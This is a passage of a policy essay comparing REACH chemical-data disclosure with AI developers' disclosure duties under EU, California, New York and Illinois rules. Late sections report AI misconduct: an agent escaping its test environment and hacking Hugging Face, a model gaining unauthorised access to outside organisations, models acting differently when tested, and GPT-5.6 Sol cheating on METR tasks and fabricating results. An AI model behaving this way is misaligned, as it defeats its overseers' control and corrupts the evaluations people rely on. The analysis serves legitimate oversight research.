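Hartung planned to make the database public, and his team was setting up a company, ToxTrack, to develop the map into an online tool. In early February 2016, ECHA warned that the work infringed copyright. Hartung agreed not to release the database until he had permission, although he could still share it with research partners.

ECHA said that it had rights over the database as a whole, and that the data inside belonged to thousands of companies. It told Chemistry World that the team should have asked before copying the entire dataset, and was using detailed study data without permission. Hartung replied that his team had used only public data, and that ECHA should not stop academics from doing so. He also pointed out that ECHA had given data to Cefic for the same purpose.

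On 11 February, the day the team published its papers, ECHA announced that it had given Cefic selected data for the AMBIT software. It had supplied similar data for the OECD's QSAR Toolbox, another tool for predicting toxicity. By selecting the data itself, ECHA could leave out the detailed summaries that companies most wanted to protect. But this arrangement also gave an industry association a usable dataset that independent researchers did not have.

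A ban on bulk copying does little to protect companies' rights, because a rival that wants to misuse a study summary to register one substance can still copy it from ECHA's website. The ban mainly affects people who want to analyse many substances, such as academics and data companies. ECHA had a better case against the data companies, because a firm that sells access to other companies' summaries could compete with owners who might want to charge for access themselves. ToxTrack made it harder to present the project as purely academic.

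### ECHA's own download

On 23 March 2017, thirteen months after the dispute became public, ECHA released a file that anyone with a free account could download. ECHA (2017) said it covered about 15,000 substances. The file contained the results of companies' studies on physical properties, toxicity and environmental effects, but not the full summaries. Cefic called it a "win-win for all stakeholders", according to HBW Insight's *Cosmetics News In Brief*.

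With this file, researchers no longer needed to write hundreds of pages of code to collect results. They could probably repeat the comparison of eye tests, for instance. But they could not use the file to study how laboratories carried out their experiments, because most of that information is in the summaries. The file covered more substances than Hartung's database but contained less about each study.

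ECHA's staff wanted to go further. In *Value of chemicals data* (December 2017), a paper for the agency's management board, they called it essential to "unlock" the databases for others to use. A study by the consultancy Gartner had given ECHA three options: improve its own operations, share data with trusted partners, or open its data to a wide audience. ECHA expected to combine elements of all three, but noted that it would always have to respect companies' ownership of the data.

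Drug companies have since shown that data owners can agree to share more. In a pilot project led by their European association, EFPIA, they released previously unpublished results of chemical tests from their archives. By May 2023, the collection contained 517 tests on 94 substances, ECHA (2023) reported. It is tiny compared with the REACH data, but it gave researchers results they could not have found in databases of published studies.

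### What users may do with the data

ECHA has kept updating the download. An index released after September 2020 listed about 23,000 substances, according to the software vendor APA Engineering. The file comes in IUCLID format, so users have to load it into their own copy of that software or extract the data with other tools.

Anyone who downloads the file must accept ECHA's *Terms and Conditions of Use of the REACH Study Results*. The terms allow four uses: research, education, writing safety data sheets, and classifying and labelling chemicals. Users may pass the data on only to people who accept the same terms in writing, and users are responsible if those recipients break the terms. ECHA does not guarantee that the data are correct or as recent as those on its website.

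It is unclear how these terms apply to campaigners. BUND searched ECHA's website to find which companies had left their dossiers unchanged. If it had used the download, it could have described its work as research, but ECHA might have disagreed. A user who seriously breaks the terms has 30 days to fix the breach. After that, ECHA can end the agreement, which obliges the user to destroy all copies, and can ask for the data to be redacted from anything the user has produced.

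Users must also get permission from anyone who holds rights over the data, and must pay any damages themselves if an owner sues. Getting permission is difficult because ECHA does not publish the name of the company that owns each report. A user could ask each substance's lead registrant, but covering the whole file would take thousands of requests.

Under ECHA's *Rechtlicher Hinweis*, the German version of the legal notice for the ECHA CHEM database, people may copy individual items, even for commercial purposes, if they credit ECHA and nobody else holds rights over the material. They need written permission to copy all or a substantial part of a database, unless the law makes an exception. ECHA also reserves the right to forbid automated copying where justified, and can block the IP address of anyone who breaks the rules.

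The legal notice gives one example of an exception, Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. This lets research organisations copy material they can lawfully access, so that they can analyse it by computer for scientific research. If Hartung had started a few years later with a European university, he would have had a much better argument for copying the website. But it would not clearly have allowed him to put the database online for everyone, or ToxTrack to build a business on it.

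Researchers continue to reuse REACH data. In *A systematic analysis of read-across within REACH registration dossiers*, Patlewicz, Karamertzanis and colleagues (2024) studied how companies use read-across and made their data and code public so others can check the analysis. OpenChemFacts' *REACH (EU)* describes a smaller project that downloaded only the parts of dossiers with test results for aquatic life and processed them with Python.

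### Three degrees of openness

People can mean three things when they call REACH data open. The data may be readable on a page, which is enough to look up a single chemical. They may be downloadable in bulk, which a researcher needs to compare thousands of chemicals. Or they may be sufficient for a toxicologist to repeat the assessment from the evidence and compare the result with the company's conclusion.

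| Information | Readable on ECHA's website | In ECHA's bulk download | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study results | Yes | Yes, unless claimed as confidential | Compare findings across many substances |
| Robust study summary | Yes, unless ECHA has accepted a claim | Only the results | Judge the study as the company describes it |
| Chemical safety report | No, only on request | No | Follow the company's reasoning, apart from redactions |
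| Full study report | No, only on request and if ECHA holds it | No | Check the summary and reanalyse the experiment |

Publishing more detail does not always make data easier to reuse. The website has more detail on each study than ECHA's downloadable file, but is much harder to analyse. A full study report would let a toxicologist check one experiment thoroughly, but someone comparing chemicals by computer would find the file more useful than a thousand scanned reports.

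ECHA's plans mostly concern bulk use. According to Fecc (2025), the European association of chemical distributors, ECHA designed ECHA CHEM so that it could grow into the EU's common data platform. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation establishing a common data platform on chemicals* (2025) creates that platform and is meant to make the data, in the words of its full title, "findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable". If ECHA let the public download full summaries from the platform, researchers could study methods as well as results, but they still could not check most of those summaries against the original reports.

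## What AI developers publish, redact and give to regulators

Environmental groups, companies and ECHA have argued over REACH data for more than a decade. Much newer rules cover AI developers' capability evidence, which is the test results and analysis they offer to show what a model can or cannot do. The EU and California already have such rules in force, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

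Suppose a developer gives its new model 200 hacking exercises to test whether it could help criminals break into computers, and the model completes 70. The evidence that the rules cover consists of the score (35%), a description of the exercises and of the tools the model could use, a transcript of each attempt, and the developer's argument that the model is safe enough to release. Someone who sees only the score can't tell whether the exercises were hard, or whether the model would have done better with more time.

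### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

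The code's chapter on safety and security appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It covers large-scale risks, including help with biological weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks and humans losing control of a model. Signatories must send two documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these duties. The first is a framework that explains how the developer assesses and limits such risks across all its models. The second, a Model Report, explains why the developer considers a particular model's risks acceptable.

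The developer in the example would have to give the score in its Model Report and describe the exercises, the scoring and the techniques it used to draw out the model's full abilities. It would also have to compare the score with human performance if it had the figures, state the conditions under which its argument for releasing the model would no longer hold, and attach at least five randomly chosen transcripts.

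Five transcripts would rarely reveal unusual behaviour. If the model did something alarming in two of the 200 attempts, five random transcripts would have only a 5% chance of including either one. The developer must add any transcript that "materially" helps to explain a risk, but it decides which ones do. The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample, but it would need about 155 of the 200 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the alarming attempts.

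The developer sends the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it, and the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report can be redacted only where national security law requires it. A developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. The developer must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months. It must also keep detailed records of its tests for at least 10 years and show them to the AI Office on request.

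### What the public sees in the EU

The Future of Life Institute's text requires signatories to publish a summary of the framework and of each Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and details whose publication would make their safeguards less effective. The summary of a Model Report need only include a high-level description of the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment. The developer in the example could probably write that it had tested the model's hacking ability and found the risk acceptable, without giving the score.

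Developers don't have to mark what they have removed or explain why. The AI Office can compare the summary with the full report, and could argue that the public needs more information to assess the risk. But the code doesn't require officials to approve each removal, as ECHA does with confidentiality claims. Developers also don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with one they have already assessed. To qualify, the new model must, among other things, score no higher than the earlier one on relevant tests.

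Article 78 of the AI Act governs how officials treat the information they receive. Its purpose, according to the preamble passage on the European Commission's *Recital 167* page, is to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, as well as public security and the effective implementation of the Act.

A critic writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2025) thought that Article 78 would favour companies in practice. The critic argued that regulators may disclose information only where "strictly necessary", a term the Act does not define, while a company can often obstruct access just by claiming confidentiality. This was largely a prediction, made a year before the AI Office could enforce the rules on these models. Signatories to the code have since promised to send unredacted reports, which makes the problem less serious for regulators. The criticism applies more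 strongly to developers that have not signed the code, and to outsiders who want officials to release what they hold.

Outsiders can still use Regulation 1049/2001, the law that ChemSec and ClientEarth used against ECHA, to request a Model Report from the AI Office's files. The regulation applies because the Office is part of the Commission. It is unclear how far Article 78 would support refusing such a request.

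### Outside evaluators under the EU code

Signatories must normally have independent experts test a model for each of the main risks before release, in addition to testing it themselves. The developer chooses the experts, who may not depend on it financially, and must explain its choice to the AI Office. If it looks early for qualified experts and cannot find any, it may go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

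Under the Future of Life Institute's version of the chapter, evaluators should get access, where appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safety restrictions, since a model trained to refuse hacking requests may appear less capable than it is. Evaluators should also have enough time, and under the code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. They may also receive training data and earlier test results once they agree to protect confidential information.

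An evaluator could therefore repeat the 200 hacking exercises with better tools to see whether the score rises above 35%, which nobody could learn from reading the developer's report. But the code does not give evaluators the right to read the full Model Report, so they may never see the developer's argument that the risk is acceptable.

The developer must give the AI Office any report that the evaluators have made available, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. The evaluators can also tell officials directly what access they received. The evaluators still decide whether to publish their findings.

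After release, signatories must also give independent evaluators free access for further testing, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential user data. The developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The public could therefore learn about a weakness that the developer left out of its own summary.

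### How the Commission has used its powers

The European Commission could enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models from 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

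According to Mondaq, some of the Commission's requests concerned model security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Other requests, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Arab48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security. Arab48 may have applied that number to the wrong set of requests, so it is unclear how many developers had to answer questions about safety.

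It is also unclear whether they had to answer. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq says that companies may ignore a simple request about an AI system, meaning a product built on a model, but can be fined if they reply with false or misleading information. It says that the Commission can require model developers to produce documents under Article 91 of the AI Act. If their answers are insufficient, the Commission can test the model under Article 92.

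The Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise. The AI Office could then check the developer's 35% score directly with its own tests, whereas in most REACH cases ECHA has only the company's account of an experiment.

In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic and concerned two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic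 model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Virkkunen's list closely matches the subjects of the August requests, so she may have meant the same letters.

Euronews also reported that the AI Office found the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. If so, these did not meet the regulator's needs even in cases that had attracted wide attention. But Euronews did not say what was missing, and someone investigating an incident needs different information from a reader assessing a model's general abilities.

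Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Some argue that the Act applies only to models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

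Signatories do not have to send the AI Office a Model Report until they put a model on the market. If the developer in the example never released its model because the hacking results were too worrying, it would not have to send those results in a Model Report, although officials might consider them the most important of all.

### What California lets developers redact

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main disclosure duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The law's text, in the entry *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to help make a weapon of mass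 destruction, commit a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage such risks. Before or when they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report with summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. They can include this information in a system card, the document that AI companies usually publish about a new model's abilities and safety tests.

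A developer may redact information if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

These conditions apply only to redactions, and a developer can leave information out of a summary without redacting anything. The developer in the example could report that it judged the risk acceptable and that the model completed 70 of 200 hacking exercises. It might not have to describe the exercises, and it would not have to publish any transcripts. Because it had redacted nothing, it would not have to justify these omissions. The decision about how much detail belongs in a summary may therefore affect readers more than the rules on redaction.

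SB 53 does not require developers to send the unredacted text to the state, and no official reviews redactions before publication. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An unnecessary redaction could make a document non-compliant, so a court could in effect overrule the developer's decision to redact. But the Attorney General would first need a reason to suspect that the hidden text should be public.

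Employees might report improper redactions. SB 53 protects those responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General that their company has broken the law and have reasonable cause to believe it. If a developer redacted the two alarming hacking attempts as trade secrets, an employee who had read the transcripts could report that they contain no trade secrets. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith, so a developer could be penalised for a summary that misrepresents its results.

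Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries are the main way California learns about a model before release, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and these reports are confidential too. The definition of these incidents is narrow. A developer whose model broke into another company's computers, without injuring anyone or causing a catastrophe, would have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls and the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the EU code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving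 its model within five days.

### What New York changed

New York's legislature originally planned to give the state more access. The first version of the RAISE Act would have let the public see a redacted safety protocol and the Attorney General read the full text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. She thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act into line with California's SB 53. The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same grounds for redaction as SB 53, the same duty to justify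 each redaction and the same five-year retention period. It no longer gives the Attorney General the right to read the unredacted version.

New York's requirements differ from California's. Developers must describe their frameworks "in detail" and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. Developers will send confidential summaries of risks from internal use to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule.

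The exemption that keeps these summaries out of public records mistakenly refers to reports under section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, although someone requesting the summaries could argue otherwise.

The new office could restore some of the lost access, because the act lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements. The New York State Senate's text specifically mentions having developers send the office their frameworks. If the office required unredacted frameworks, officials could judge whether the redactions in the public versions were necessary. They would still need a separate rule to see the full evidence behind a transparency report.

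### Auditors in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, enacted by July 2026, also lets developers decide what to redact, on the same grounds and with the same duty to give reasons. From 2028, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York requires this.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor read the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under it, along with any other material the auditor reasonably needs. But it also lets the developer make the auditor work on the developer's premises and forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes. These restrictions may keep the details of a hacking test from leaking, but they would also make it harder to check a long report or compare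 hundreds of transcripts.

The audit covers compliance, including whether the developer followed its own framework. If the developer promised in its framework to test hacking ability, the auditor can check that it ran the test and accurately reported the score of 35%. The auditor does not have to judge whether the exercises were hard enough or whether the risk is acceptable. The law requires the auditor to have technical expertise, so it might notice a weak test, but it could still find that the developer had complied.

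Auditors could be an important check on redactions, because the redaction rule is among the requirements they audit. An auditor could compare the redacted and unredacted versions of a document and report that a redaction was unnecessary. However, the auditor could not publish the missing text, and the developer can redact the audit report before publishing it. If the developer removed the auditor's criticism without a lawful reason, it would commit another violation, but outsiders might not be able to tell.

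Illinois officials, like the public, may not see what a developer redacts from its audit report. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and the redacted report, and send the redacted report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The act allows the same redactions even if these offices ask for access. It exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently thought officials might obtain one, but no clause on the audit entitles them to it.

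The auditor also has a possible conflict of interest. The law forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the findings. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so a strict auditor may worry that it won't be hired again. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, says developers that fail to obtain an audit may face civil penalties.

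Illinois also requires developers to publish the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". Researchers could then collect results from many models more easily, but they could not verify those results unless the summaries also described the tests.

### Who sees what under each regime

| Regime | Public | What the developer may redact or remove | Regulator only | Outside reviewer only |
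|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, if necessary to assess or reduce the risks | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards; no reasons required | Full framework and Model Report, with test methods and sample transcripts; incident reports | Access to less restricted versions of the model; evaluators may publish their findings |
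| California SB 53 | Framework; summaries of risk assessments and their results | Trade secrets, and information affecting cybersecurity, public safety, national security or compliance with other laws; reasons required | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | No access required |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Framework described "in detail"; the same summaries as in California | Same grounds as California; reasons required | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | No access required |
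| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | The same summaries as in California; framework and redacted audit report from 2028 | Same grounds as California; reasons required | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | From 2028, unredacted versions of published documents and other material the auditor needs |

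## Where the comparison between chemical and AI disclosure holds and fails

AI developers still decide much of what the public learns about their tests. Researchers have proposed rules that would give developers less choice, and the proposals differ in much the same way as the arguments about REACH. Some would require developers to publish the evidence, others to publish a redacted version, and others to give the details only to governments and trusted experts.

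### Publishing the evidence

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls for "extreme transparency" in research on making AI systems safe. Researchers would register their test plans in advance, then release their data, the model versions they tested and their testing software, so that others could find mistakes before anyone relied on the results. The paper cites clinical-trial registries as one precedent. They record a trial before anyone knows the outcome, which makes an unfavourable result harder to hide.

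Companies' past conduct gives another reason for openness. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, point to industries that used flawed or selective evidence to claim their products were safe. Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and asbestos companies called their products harmless although their internal research showed otherwise. The paper also cites Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests. Publishing the manipulated results would not have exposed the company, however, so that case better supports outside testing.

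Full publication is hardest to defend for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the questions and correct answers may themselves be dangerous.

### Redacting it, with a check

STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. It lets developers withhold dangerous details if they share those details with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body about what it saw. ECHA does less than such a body, because it can let a company withhold a study summary without vouching for the study.

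*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting what papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, can claim from undisclosed evidence. Researchers would publish their test materials unless that created a serious risk, in which case they would show them to a confidential panel. If they couldn't do that either, they could mention the result but not use it to claim that a model was safe enough to release. REACH has no such restriction, so a company can withhold a study summary and still rely on the study in its registration.

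In its pilot, the panel would review at most five papers per conference cycle, and developers could avoid review by publishing on their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that developers want the legitimacy of peer review.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting AI developers redact security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive and third-party confidential information from outside assessments, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes similar limits on redaction and discusses an exit clause under which a developer could block the findings but would still have to disclose the assessment's purpose and dates. This clause might persuade more developers to take part, but it would also let them suppress the reports that readers most need.

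*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that describing how a developer trains a model to behave well will generally not reveal a specific weakness, but describing the developer's monitoring systems might help someone evade them.

### Giving the details to governments and experts

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes the most developed argument for restricted disclosure. Under its proposal for "differential disclosure", only governments would receive commercially sensitive details about how developers build and use their models. Governments, independent experts and other participating developers would receive test results and incident reports. A developer would have to contribute information to receive any.

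Officials would then have the evidence they need to act, while rivals would not learn how a model was built and criminals would have fewer chances to obtain dangerous details. Kolt and colleagues also warn that a legal duty to disclose test results could deter some developers from testing rigorously. Cefic makes a similar argument about chemical research, but the argument applies less to the safety tests that REACH requires, because chemical companies have less freedom than AI developers to choose an easy test.

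Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also favoured sharing general insights widely and restricting detailed scenarios to trusted technical bodies. Some suggested protecting developers from liability for what they report, since they might otherwise suppress it.

All this depends on governments being able to protect, understand and act on the information they receive, an ability that Kolt and colleagues describe as a new "muscle" governments still have to develop. It also depends on developers sending the information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks for its promises to share information with governments and other developers, because the promises relied on wording such as "may" and "aim to".

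Software might offer options between full disclosure and secrecy. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) discusses ways to let people use information for an agreed purpose without letting them misuse it. Someone who receives a document can normally copy it, but a computer system could let an evaluator run an approved analysis on test records and receive only the result. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the non-profit OpenMined has built such systems and used one in a project with the UK AI Safety Institute. An evaluator limited to approved questions may still miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

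### What AI researchers take from chemicals law

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites REACH, along with American registers of medicines and nuclear materials, as a precedent for requiring developers to register their most capable AI models. Most of the register would be confidential, but businesses could check whether a model was registered and would face fines for using an unregistered one. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) uses REACH's definitions of research to help interpret the EU's AI law.

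These authors use REACH as a model for registration and for legal definitions. This section adds a comparison of AI reports with ECHA's rules on publication and confidentiality. McCaslin and colleagues rely more on medicine, including the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials.

### Where the two fields are alike

Chemical companies and AI developers both test their own products and report the results themselves. Either can make a product look safer by choosing favorable tests. McCaslin and colleagues warn, for example, that a developer might report scores only for a model with its safeguards switched on.

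But a chemical company gains nothing from a result that makes its substance look toxic, whereas an AI developer may want customers to know that its model is good at biology. If the developer advertised that skill but reported poor biology scores in its safety tests, readers would have reason to be suspicious.

In both fields, readers mostly get summaries. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM, a set of reporting criteria they had helped to write, to assess the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For one test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, while the Gemini report met no more than 5 of 19 for any test. No report included an example question, full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or the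 results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

These omissions can affect how readers judge a model's abilities. Google's report, for example, compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that the model beat them on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Reed and colleagues chose companies that already published more than most, and they thought reports had generally become more detailed over time.

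The comparison is weaker when it comes to staff shortages. ECHA cannot read all its dossiers closely because there are tens of thousands of them. Twelve leading AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to a report that Vishwarupe and colleagues cite, so officials could plausibly read every report on a major new model. But they lack people who can judge a virology or hacking test. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that there are few such reviewers and that some have ties to the developers.

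### Where they differ

Publishing an AI test can ruin it, whereas publishing the method of a rat study does not affect how rats respond in later studies. Developers may later train models on text that includes the test questions, and a model that has memorised the answers will seem more capable than it is. A developer could also train its model to fail the published questions. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so a transcript may show a problem that the score does not.

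ECHA mainly considers commercial harm when a company asks for confidentiality. An AI regulator would also have to consider whether publishing a detail could help an attacker, which requires different expertise. A developer could then cite security to hide a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

AI also has no equivalent of the standard laboratory guidelines that chemical companies follow, and developers often change the test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, in which the model had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder version in which the model had to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so the newer model was better. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio published it after OpenAI's report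 came out.

ECHA's distinction between results and summaries would work badly for AI because a percentage score tells readers very little without the test's format, scoring method and human comparison. McKernon and colleagues thought in 2024 that it was too early to require standard tests and that governments should instead ask developers for details of the tests they had chosen.

AI models also change faster than chemicals. ChemSec waited almost five years for a court ruling on its request for chemical data. During a similar wait, an AI developer would probably replace its model several times, so a right to request documents is less useful for AI than automatic publication at release. Commercial secrets should also become less valuable as models age, so developers could publish some details after a year or two, but instructions for making a pathogen would stay dangerous for much longer.

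Finally, several companies often register the same chemical, while an AI model usually has one developer. An AI company cannot use a rival's test results to show that its own model is safe, so the free-riding argument for secrecy is much weaker. A company could still copy a rival's costly set of test questions or a clever way of drawing out a model's abilities.

Because each model has only one developer, there is also no second company to file its own account of it. Outsiders can partly make up for this by testing released models themselves, which usually costs much less than running an animal study. SecureBio, for example, could retest o3 without OpenAI's test records. But outsiders can normally test only the version with safeguards, unless the developer lets anyone download the model.

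### Sorting a report on biological risk

Suppose a developer reports that its model cannot give expert-level help with virology experiments. It asked the model 100 questions about experiments that had gone wrong, and the model answered 34 correctly. Fifteen virologists averaged 50%. The developer had decided beforehand that a score below 40% would show that the model lacked the capability.

| Part of the report | Who should see it | Reason |
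|---|---|---|
| Headline result, with its margin of error and the 40% threshold | Public | The score gives an attacker almost no help, and readers need the threshold to judge the conclusion |
| Task design | Public in redacted form; full question set to the regulator | Readers need the format, scoring method and a sample question, but the full set could reveal dangerous details or spoil the test |
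| Number of attempts | Public | It can change the meaning of the score and reveals nothing dangerous |
| Tools allowed | Public in redacted form; methods of bypassing safeguards to the regulator | Web access or specialist software can raise the score, but a working bypass would help attackers |
| Human baseline | Public, without names | Readers need to know who the experts were and whether they took the same test |
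| Raw transcripts | Regulator only | They may contain correct dangerous steps, and one missed redaction could do harm |

The public details are enough to challenge the developer's conclusion. With 100 questions, the margin of error covers scores from about 25% to 43%, so the model's true score could be above the threshold.

The number of attempts could matter even more. If the model had a 34% chance of answering each question correctly, a user who could make five independent attempts and recognise a correct answer would get one about 87% of the time (1 − 0.66⁵). Real models fail some questions on every attempt, so the true figure would be lower, but a single-attempt score could still understate the danger.

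STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, supports most of this sorting. For instance, it suggests that a developer can black out a pathogen's name and the laboratory steps in a sample question while leaving enough to show how hard the question is. It would also let developers withhold methods of bypassing safeguards if an independent body had seen them. Kolt and colleagues would restrict more, sharing evaluations of a model's general biology skills only with governments.

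Under Vishwarupe and colleagues' proposal, the developer's claim would count as strong but qualified, because a confidential panel could examine what the public could not. In the proposal's sample submission, the researchers have to admit that they did not estimate how often their automated grader made mistakes. Readers can take that into account without seeing the questions.

The regulator should also publish how many transcripts its staff read and whether these supported the score. Otherwise, readers could not tell whether anyone had checked the transcripts they cannot see.

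### How cheating changed a measurement

In June 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a version with fewer restrictions, and the model's unedited reasoning.

METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one software task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that set out the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored such attempts:

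| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If METR had published only the 11.3 hours from its usual rule, the model would have looked unremarkable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* put that figure roughly level with the one for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Instead, METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, partly because of other test scores OpenAI had shared.

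According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged in its own report that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. METR showed how much the cheating could affect a widely used measure of AI progress. When chemical companies interpret a study, they also make choices that can affect the result, and readers of the summary may never learn of them.

METR was less independent than this outcome suggests. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR said it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR was somewhat reassured by OpenAI's ability to detect misbehaviour, partly because the company had told it about internal incidents.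 Readers could not check that judgement, and OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing a harsher one based on the same incidents.
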